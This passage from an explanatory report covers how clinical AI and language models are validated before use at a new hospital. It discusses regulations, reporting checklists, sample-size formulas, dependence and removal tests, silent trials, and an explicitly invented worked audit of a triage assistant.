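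Under Article 26, hospitals and other organisations that use a high-risk system must also make sure that any input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. If a provider substantially modifies a system in a way it had not planned for at the first assessment, it must have the system assessed again. Planning changes in advance can avoid this, as with FDA's change plans.

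None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, had postponed them. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems in sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The delay gives standards bodies more time to write the technical standards that will turn phrases like "as resilient as possible" into tests. Those standards could bring dependence tests into European practice without any change to the Act.

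### Reporting standards and guidance on language models

TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is a 27-item checklist for papers about clinical prediction models. It has no legal force, but journals can require authors to follow it. Authors should define every predictor, including how and when it was measured, and describe how the test data differed from the development data in setting, patients, predictors and outcomes.

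TRIPOD+AI is more useful for finding leaks than ONC's model card was because it asks when predictors were measured. A complete report on a sepsis model would list antibiotic orders among the predictors and state when they became available to the model. A reader could compare those times with the definition of sepsis onset and suspect label leakage without access to the model. The checklist doesn't include a removal test to confirm the leak. It also applies to published studies, and many commercial models have no published study.

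The US guidance on language models is voluntary. In its 2023 *AI Risk Management Framework*, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends that organisations demonstrate performance in conditions similar to those of use and document how far the results generalise. In a 2024 supplement on generative AI, it notes that models' sensitivity to prompts may widen the gap between benchmark results and performance in real use. A NIST draft from January 2026, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, covers how to choose and report test settings, including prompts and the software around the model.

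Reporting the settings would let a company see that a supplier's wrapper or harness differs from its own, but not how much the difference changes the score. Measuring that requires testing with at least a second wrapper or harness. Britain's AI Security Institute publishes Inspect, free software that lets testers run the same tasks under different prompts and harnesses. This makes the comparison cheap, though nobody is required to make it.

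The table compares the instruments. Outside the "Binding" column, "No" means that there is no explicit requirement or recommendation.

| Instrument | Binding | External validation | Local validation | Input disclosure | Dependence test | Repeat after change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA draft on AI devices | No | Independent test data | No | To FDA | No | Monitoring |
| FDA guidance on change plans | No | Depends on plan | For site-specific changes | If inputs change | No | Yes |
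| ONC rule to December 27, 2026 | Yes | Results, if any | Results, if any | Some patient data | No | Update schedule |
| ONC rule from December 28, 2026 | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| US nondiscrimination rule | Yes | No | No | Hospital checks for six traits | No | Ongoing duty |
| Joint Commission guidance | No | Ask supplier | Yes | Ask supplier | No | Yes |
| EU AI Act | From 2027 and 2028 | Not by name | Data must suit the setting | Mainly to authorities | Not by name | If substantial |
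| TRIPOD+AI | No | Report if done | Report if done | All predictors | No | No |
| NIST guidance | No | No | Conditions like those of use | No | No | Monitoring |

### Who should validate, and who should pay

With the American disclosure duties ending and the European ones postponed, more of the checking falls to the hospitals that use the models. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues had already argued for local checks in a 2023 commentary, *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*. They argue that a model's success at one outside hospital is weak evidence that it will work at the next, because patients, equipment and routines differ between hospitals and change over time. They propose that each site test a model before using it and keep repeating the test.

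The cases in medicine support much of this. Epic's revised sepsis model needed very different thresholds at Michigan and Emory, and Michigan could not have found the right one by testing at Emory. A one-off test also goes out of date if, for example, a hospital replaces its Fujifilm scanners or the supplier updates the model, because the hospital no longer uses the combination of scanner and model that was tested.

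External validation is still useful because a hospital can read the results before it spends anything and can compare products tested on the same patients. It also exposes a model's reliance on cues specific to the developer's hospital, without any work by the buyer. The word "replaced" therefore seems too strong. A poor external result is a good reason not to buy a model, though a good result doesn't settle whether the model will work at the buyer's hospital.

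The main objection to local validation is its cost, which falls most heavily on small hospitals. Someone has to extract the records, decide which patients had the disease, and analyse the results. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) found from a 2023 national survey that 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of these, 61% had checked accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked for bias. About a quarter of all hospitals were therefore using models without reporting a local accuracy check. Hospitals with high operating margins and those in larger systems were more likely to have checked accuracy locally.

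The survey relied on hospitals' own reports, so the 61% may include some very light checks. It also predates the repeal of the model card requirement. Without that requirement, the hospitals with the fewest staff will have to ask suppliers for the same facts themselves.

Money doesn't solve the whole problem, because a small hospital may have too few cases. When healthy patients greatly outnumber sick ones, a standard approximation gives the margin of error for an AUC *A* measured on *n* sick patients:

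margin = 1.96 × √[(2A² ÷ (1 + A) − A²) ÷ n]

For an AUC of 0.80, this gives:

| Patients with the disease | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| 20 | ±0.12 |
| 39 | ±0.08 |
| 110 | ±0.05 |
| 440 | ±0.025 |

If 5% of stays involve sepsis, a hospital needs 2,200 stays to collect 110 cases. At 1,000 stays a year, that would take more than two years, and the supplier could update the model in the meantime. One year's 50 cases would give a margin of about 0.07, small enough to detect a very poor model but too large to detect a modest decline. Hospitals could pool their data, but the result would again be an average over places that may differ, as it was for the pneumonia detector.

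Repeated checks are also harder to interpret once a sepsis alarm is in use, because its alerts can affect which patients are counted as sepsis cases. This alone can make accuracy look better in the second year than in the first, and a hospital can't easily return to a silent trial once its staff rely on the alarm.

Recording how staff respond to a model's output is cheaper. Nonalgorithmic recommends that hospitals record overridden alerts and reversed outputs, and gives an example from a Medicare pilot that uses AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and human review raised the share to 84%. Reviewers therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not, or 58%. This isn't quite an error rate, since the AI may have referred some requests to reviewers because it was unsure. The figure also doesn't explain the reversals,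 so someone would still have to test which inputs had kept the AI from approving those requests.

Dependence tests suit a small hospital better than accuracy tests because staff don't have to review charts to establish who was sick. The hospital could take 200 past alerts, delete the antibiotic orders from the records, and count how many alerts disappear. If 20 do, then 10% of the alerts depend on those orders, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. Staff would still have to check that the edited records resemble those of real patients.

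The obstacle is that the hospital needs a way to run altered records through the supplier's model. A supplier can do this far more cheaply than its customers, and if the model is identical everywhere, every buyer could use the results of one set of removal tests. If each site tunes the model, as with Epic's current one, the tests have to be repeated on the tuned version with local records.

The supplier could therefore pay for dependence tests on each version it sells and provide a tool for repeating them, while the hospital pays for choosing a threshold and checking performance on its own patients. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 former disclosures into their purchase contracts and to require them again with every update. A large hospital system could add removal tests to that list, but a small hospital has much less power to negotiate and would benefit most if regulators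 required the tests for everyone.

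## A check before deployment, built from these cases

Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022), in *The medical algorithmic audit*, set out a procedure for finding a medical model's errors before they harm patients. The auditor defines what the model is for, maps how it could fail, gathers documents and data, runs tests, and decides what to do about the results. To audit what a model depends on before a move, the auditor also has to record how each cue will differ at the new site and which changes ought to alter the output. That gives eight steps:

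1. List every cue the model receives, including those nobody meant to supply, because nobody will test a cue that isn't on the list.
2. Record whether each cue will be absent, changed or differently related to the outcome at the new site. Cues that stay the same can wait.
3. Write down which changes should alter the output, before there are any results to explain away.
4. Choose a test for each cue. The choice depends on how much access the supplier gives.
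5. Work out how many cases each test needs, since a small test can miss a serious dependence.
6. Test likely combinations, because one cue can stand in for another.
7. Run a silent trial, which may reveal cues missing from the list.
8. Approve, restrict, repair or reject the model, and decide what will trigger a new test.

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to rate arriving patients as emergency, same-day or routine, and a rural clinic with no feed of laboratory results wants to use it too. This triage assistant and all its figures are invented.

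### Listing the cues

The list should come from the exact input the model receives, because a supplier's description may leave things out. For the triage assistant, the auditor can save a few complete prompts. These contain the nurse's note and the patient's pulse, but also a room number, an arrival time, the headings of the hospital's form and a list of the blood tests doctors have ordered. Liu and colleagues recommend a diagram that follows the data from its collection to the model, including every conversion. It also helps to ask staff who fills in each field and when, since a field that someone completes after forming an opinion can reveal that opinion to the model.

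A model can also use a blank field as a cue. Suppose 400 of 1,000 hospital patients have blood tests and 80 of them are emergencies, while 600 have no blood tests and 12 of them are emergencies. At the hospital, patients with an empty laboratory section then have a 2% risk. At the clinic, every laboratory section is empty. Even if the clinic's patients were exactly like the hospital's, 9.2% of them would be emergencies, but an assistant that had learned the hospital's pattern would treat the blank as a sign of low risk. "Absent" is therefore an incomplete entry for laboratory results, because the blank will also have a different relation to the outcome at the clinic.

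An auditor with a long list needs to rank it. Liu and colleagues use a *risk priority number*, which combines scores for a failure's severity, its frequency and how hard it is to notice. In their hip fracture example, the auditor scored severity and frequency from 1 to 4 and left out the third score because staff could not easily notice most of the failures. Multiplying the two scores might give 4 × 4 = 16 for the blank laboratory section and 2 × 4 = 8 for a new set of headings. Liu and colleagues warn against using any such number as a safety threshold, because the scores are subjective and only good for ranking.

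The most serious objection to this approach is that any list will miss some cues. Reviewing errors next to correct answers can reveal some of them, as it did with the deformed hips in Adelaide, and the image-altering network that DeGrave's team used can suggest others. But both methods use only cases already collected, so they cannot find a cue that first appears at the new site.

### Deciding what should alter the output

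*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) uses the word *contract* for a statement of expected behaviour specific enough for a test to prove wrong. Two examples are "moving a patient from room 2 to room 5 should not alter the rating" and "lowering the oxygen level from 97% to 85% should make the rating more urgent". "The assistant should be robust" is too vague to test. As with the reworded patient messages, the audit needs some changes that should alter the output and some that should not.

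Laboratory results are a harder case because they are a legitimate input, and removing them may reasonably reduce the assistant's accuracy. The clinic's nurses also rate patients without laboratory results, so their current performance is the fair comparison. The contract could require that the assistant, without results, does at least as well as the nurses and does not shift towards less urgent ratings.

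### Choosing the tests

Removal and swap tests are enough for most cues. For fields attached to a language model's input, such as ratings or quality labels, *Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (2026) describes a fuller test. The tester keeps the question and the right answer fixed and tries the field in four ways: removed, attached to the right answer, attached to a wrong answer, and attached to every answer. In the paper's toy example, the model is asked for 2 + 2 and the field lists a reward of 5 for the answer "5", so a model that picks "5" is following the field.

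The tester then reports accuracy without the field, accuracy when the field is misleading, and how often the model follows the misleading field. Unreadable answers stay in the total, so failing to answer can't raise a model's score. If the triage prompt includes a priority that a receptionist chose, this test would show whether the assistant copies it. The test works only for fields the tester has noticed.

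A patient's record may contain a hundred sentences, any of which could matter. *Context attribution* estimates how much each part of a prompt contributed to an answer. The simplest way is to delete one sentence at a time, which takes as many extra runs as there are sentences. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, reduce the cost as follows:

1. Delete a random selection of sentences, on average half of them.
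2. Record how likely the model now is to give its original answer.
3. Repeat with other random selections. One example used 32 for a text of 98 sentences.
4. Fit a weighted sum that predicts the likelihood from which sentences were present, with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. The remaining weights are the scores.

The penalty helps because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. Random deletion also handles redundancy better than single deletions. In the earlier example of an X-ray with a stamp and a dark border, deleting either cue alone changed nothing. Random deletion would remove each cue about half the time, and the other cue would matter in those runs, so each would be assigned about half of the full effect.

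The method needs the probabilities of the model's outputs, which some suppliers don't provide, and it explains one answer at a time. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, also note that fast methods of this kind have no guaranteed accuracy and can fail when parts of a prompt interact. Their own method has a guarantee, under an assumption about how smoothly the model's output responds as parts of the prompt fade out. The number of runs it needs depends on the precision wanted, not the length of the prompt. But it requires access to the model's internal calculations, and they tried it only on a small model. It also estimates the effect of deleting one part at a time, so it would still miss the stamp and the border.

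Context attribution can also give a low score to a passage that supports the answer, because the model has already learned its content in training. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) compared four methods before and after training models on some of the same material in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*. For one Llama model, the passage rankings from before and after training had an agreement score of only 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement.

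They treat this as a failure of the methods. For an auditor it is only partly a failure, since a low score correctly indicates that deleting the passage would change little. But the auditor may draw the wrong conclusion from that score. If the prompt includes the hospital's chest pain protocol and the assistant has memorised it, deleting it will have no effect, and the auditor may decide that protocols don't matter. The clinic's protocol may be different, and the assistant might still follow the hospital's. Swapping in the clinic's protocol would test this.

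### Tests that need the training process

Brown and colleagues developed a test for developers who suspect that a model uses a patient characteristic such as age as a shortcut. They gave a network that detects fluid around the lungs a second task, predicting the patient's age, and varied whether and how strongly training rewarded or penalised the network for representing age. They trained five networks at each of 25 settings, producing 125 networks that encoded age to different degrees. If the networks that encode age more strongly also have more unequal error rates between young and old patients, the training setup produces a shortcut.

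In the original data, the rank correlation between how strongly the model encoded age and how unequal its errors were had a strength of 0.22. It rose to 0.67 when the researchers selected patients so that those with fluid were about 11 years older on average, and no significant correlation remained when they balanced the ages. A separate model for skin conditions also encoded age strongly and had unequal errors, and patients with acne were 18.6 years younger than the others. But varying how strongly that model encoded age made no significant difference to the inequality in its errors. A strong association between a cue and the disease is therefore a good reason to test whether the cue affects the model's errors, but the association alone doesn't show this effect.

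The test requires the training code, the computing power to train many models and a record of each patient's age. Brown and colleagues say it detects whether a shortcut is present but does not measure its size. The result also describes the training setup, whereas a buyer needs to know about one finished model.

That difference matters because of what D'Amour and colleagues call *underspecification*, which is when a training procedure can produce many models that score equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently elsewhere. They trained 15 versions of a model that predicts sudden kidney injury from hospital records, using three types of network with five random starting points each. On ordinary test data, the versions' scores ranged only from 34.6 to 36.6 on a 100-point measure of precision.

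The researchers then shifted the time of day of every entry and removed all blood tests except a basic panel that includes the main measure of kidney function. Scores fell and varied more. The changes affected two versions that differed only in their random starting point to very different degrees, and most of the decisions that flipped were for different patients in each version. Moving the triage assistant involves similar changes, so even a version that differs only in its random starting point would need its own audit.

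A model's result on one stress test also poorly predicts its result on another. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their ordinary accuracy was between 83.4% and 84.4%, but their results on tests for different shortcuts were usually only weakly correlated. A model that ignores misspellings may still be misled by two sentences that share many words.

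### When the supplier keeps the model closed

A buyer often can't see inside a proprietary model. According to Liu and colleagues, being able to submit new cases and read the outputs provides most of the benefit of full access. This seems right for measuring dependence, since removal and swap tests need nothing more. What the buyer can test depends on what the supplier offers:

| Access | Tests available |
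|---|---|
| Past outputs only | Matched test sets, comparison of subgroups |
| Outputs for cases the buyer submits | Removal, swap and combination tests |
| Output probabilities as well | Context attribution by random deletion |
| Internal calculations | Decoding tests, Liaw's method |
| Training code and data | Brown's shortcut test, versions with other random starting points |

If the supplier refuses to run altered records, the buyer can ask the supplier to run the tests itself on cases the buyer has chosen. If the supplier refuses this too, the buyer has only past outputs to examine. When a cue is certain to disappear at the new site, having only past outputs is reason enough not to approve the model.

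### How many cases

In a paired test, the model handles each case twice, once as it was and once with the cue altered. Write *b* for the share of cases that go from right to wrong, *c* for the share that go from wrong to right, and *m* for the margin of error. The change in accuracy is *c* − *b*, and the number of pairs needed for 95% confidence is:

n = 1.96² × [(b + c) − (b − c)²] ÷ m²

If correctness changes in 10% of pairs, about equally in both directions, a margin of 1.5 points takes 3.84 × 0.10 ÷ 0.015², or about 1,700 pairs. Other combinations are:

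| Pairs in which correctness changes | Margin of 3 points | Margin of 1.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 85 | 340 |
| 5% | 215 | 850 |
| 10% | 430 | 1,700 |
| 20% | 850 | 3,400 |

Pairing greatly reduces the number of patients needed. If the auditor instead ran the original version on one group of patients and the altered version on another, the same 1.5-point margin would require about 5,500 patients in each group, assuming accuracy around 80%. The auditor won't know *b* and *c* in advance but can estimate them from 100 or 200 pairs. Random variation in a language model's output increases both, which increases the number of pairs needed.

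Emergencies need their own calculation because a small drop in overall accuracy can hide a large drop among emergency patients. If 9.2% of hospital patients are emergencies, getting 430 emergency pairs requires about 4,700 past visits. A large hospital has that many, which is one reason to run the paired tests on its records rather than the clinic's.

Testing many cues also makes false positives more likely. A 95% interval misses the true value one time in 20. If an auditor tests 20 harmless cues and the results are independent, the chance that at least one will appear to matter is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% error rate by the number of tests. For 20 cues, this replaces 1.96 in the formula with 3.02 and raises the number of pairs required from 1,700 to about 4,100. With one original and 20 altered versions of each case, the model has to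 run about 85,000 times. Doctors need to label each case only once, provided the alterations don't change the right answer.

The correction protects against false alarms, but an auditor has more reason to fear approving a bad model. Suppose the auditor approves a model only if every cue passes, and a cue passes only if the worst loss in its interval is tolerable. Testing more cues then doesn't make a bad model more likely to pass, so approval needs no correction. However, more sound models will fail on some cue by chance. The auditor can retest a failed cue on fresh cases, with the number of retests fixed beforehand. Liu and colleagues similarly advise treating a poor result in one of many small subgroups as a lead to confirm in a larger sample.

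### Testing combinations

Eight cues can be present or absent in 256 combinations, and 20 cues in more than a million. The new site will have only one or a few of these combinations, so a practical first test is to alter all the cues at once to make each old record look as it would there. If accuracy falls, the auditor can restore the cues one at a time to see which ones improve it. With eight cues, this takes nine altered versions of each case instead of 255.

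Changing everything at once can hide errors that cancel out, so the auditor should also count how many individual answers change. The auditor should then jointly test cues that come from the same source. For the triage assistant, these include the lab values and the list of lab orders, since either one indicates that a doctor was worried enough to order blood tests.

### The silent trial

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a cue that nobody had listed. The paper's model uses ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney will need surgery for a blockage. Its AUC was 0.90 on the hospital's old images. In a silent run on new patients at the same hospital, its AUC was 0.50, and it classified all 523 kidneys as blocked.

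The team first suspected that the new patients were younger and that a different share of the blockages were on the right side. Giving the model the age and side raised the AUC only to 0.51. They then noticed that the old images were JPEG files and the new ones PNG files. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUC to 0.84, or 0.85 when the model was also given the age and side. But at the threshold the team had chosen, the model still wrongly flagged about 70% of the healthy kidneys. After retraining with the new cases, the image-only model reached an AUC of 0.92 in a second silent trial and wrongly flagged 48% of the healthy kidneys.

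A silent trial also tests the supply of data. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* lists what to check: whether the required inputs arrive reliably, whether more of them are missing than before, and whether delays or the number of alerts make the model impractical. A silent trial cannot show how staff will respond to the output, since they don't see it. For the same reason, it cannot test claims that a tool reduces pathologists' workload, as *High Time for Pathology AI* points out.

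At a small site, a silent trial is much better at finding faults than at proving safety. If a clinic sees 20 patients a day and 4% are emergencies, it will have about 32 emergencies in eight working weeks. Even if the assistant rates all 32 correctly, its true miss rate could be as high as 9%, so most of the statistical evidence has to come from the paired tests.

Hospitals have little guidance on running these trials. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* searched 891 articles and found 75 trials that met its criteria, but no formal guidelines. Most of the trials reported measures such as AUC, while far fewer checked the model's outputs against what clinicians at the site found. An international project called CANAIRI is writing guidelines, and its leader would like silent trials to become mandatory, according to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global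 guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

### Approval, restriction, repair and re-testing

The auditor should set the pass marks before the tests begin. Liu and colleagues also suggest *hard stop thresholds*, minimum levels of performance below which staff immediately stop using the model. Agreeing on these thresholds in advance avoids an argument when people have most reason to keep a convenient tool.

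If a model fails only for some patients, the site can restrict it to the others, provided staff can recognise the affected patients before the model runs. A clinic can exclude children this way, for example, but not patients whose illness the model will underestimate. Liu and colleagues add that excluding a group may leave it with worse care than everyone else.

Repair usually means retraining the model without the cue or making the cue uninformative. This sometimes lowers accuracy at the original site, and developers may object to it for that reason. When Brown and colleagues reduced the age information in their fluid detector, errors became slightly more equal between ages but overall performance fell. But with an enlarged-heart detector that had used race as a shortcut, they found versions that were fairer and just as accurate. D'Amour and colleagues removed the time stamps from the kidney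 model with no loss on ordinary test data.

A model will probably lose some accuracy at the original site if the cue removed from it does predict the outcome there. But a clinic that will never have the cue gains nothing from accuracy that depends on it, so the relevant measure for that clinic is accuracy under its own conditions. The original site can keep the old version, but that means maintaining two versions.

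A model should be re-tested after any new version, and after any change to the equipment, forms or software that supply its inputs. Because of underspecification, a new version can depend on different inputs even if it scores the same as the old one. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026) found little direct evidence on how organisations monitor, adapt and retire models in practice, so it is hard to say how often they re-test them.

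### The triage assistant

The auditor takes 1,700 past hospital visits for which a panel of doctors has agreed on the right rating. Of these, 156 were emergencies. With full records, the assistant is right 86% of the time. A cue passes if the loss of accuracy, taken at the upper end of the margin of error, is under three percentage points.

| Cue | At the clinic | Should the rating change? | Test | Change in accuracy, in points | Decision |
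|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory values | Absent | Not towards less urgent | Delete | −2.9 ± 1.3 | Repair |
| Laboratory orders | Absent | No | Delete | −0.4 ± 0.9 | Pass alone |
| Values and orders | Absent | Not towards less urgent | Delete both | −10.0 ± 1.8 | Repair |
| Room number | Absent | No | Swap between patients | −0.6 ± 0.8 | Pass |
| Arrival by ambulance | Rare, even in emergencies | No | Change to "by car" | −3.5 ± 1.2 | Repair |
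| Arrival time | Daytime only | No | Shift by 12 hours | −0.2 ± 0.7 | Pass |
| Form headings | Different | No | Use the clinic's form | −1.1 ± 1.0 | Pass |
| Oxygen level | Same | Yes, more urgent | Lower to 85% | Not applicable: 96% of ratings rose | Pass |

Deleting the values and orders together lowered the assistant's score by 10 points, three times the sum of the losses from deleting each alone, because either one is enough to indicate that a doctor was worried. The more serious problem is that the assistant then rated 47 of the 156 emergencies too low, compared with 8 when it had full records, because it had learned that a blank laboratory section means a mild illness.

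The supplier retrains the assistant without the ambulance field. It also deletes the laboratory sections from randomly chosen training records, so that a blank no longer predicts anything. On 1,700 new visits, again including 156 emergencies, the retrained version is right 85% of the time with laboratory results and 82% without them. Nurses who rate the same records without results are right 78% of the time. The hospital keeps the old version, which is one percentage point more accurate there.

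Without results, the new version still rates 12 of the 156 emergencies too low, and the true rate could be from about 4% to 13%. The clinic therefore lets the assistant raise a nurse's rating but not lower it, so an emergency is missed only if both the nurse and the assistant rate it too low. This rule causes some unnecessary transfers to the hospital.

In the silent trial, a doctor reviewing the ratings finds that the assistant rated a patient as routine who had hit their head while on blood thinners. The clinic's software cuts notes off after 250 characters, and the nurse had written the medicines last. The paired tests could not have found this because they all used complete notes. The clinic removes the limit and repeats the trial before anyone acts on a rating.

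The approval lapses if the supplier updates the model, or if the clinic changes its form or buys a portable blood analyser. Nurses would probably use the analyser on the patients who worried them most, so a blank laboratory section would again suggest that a patient was only mildly ill.
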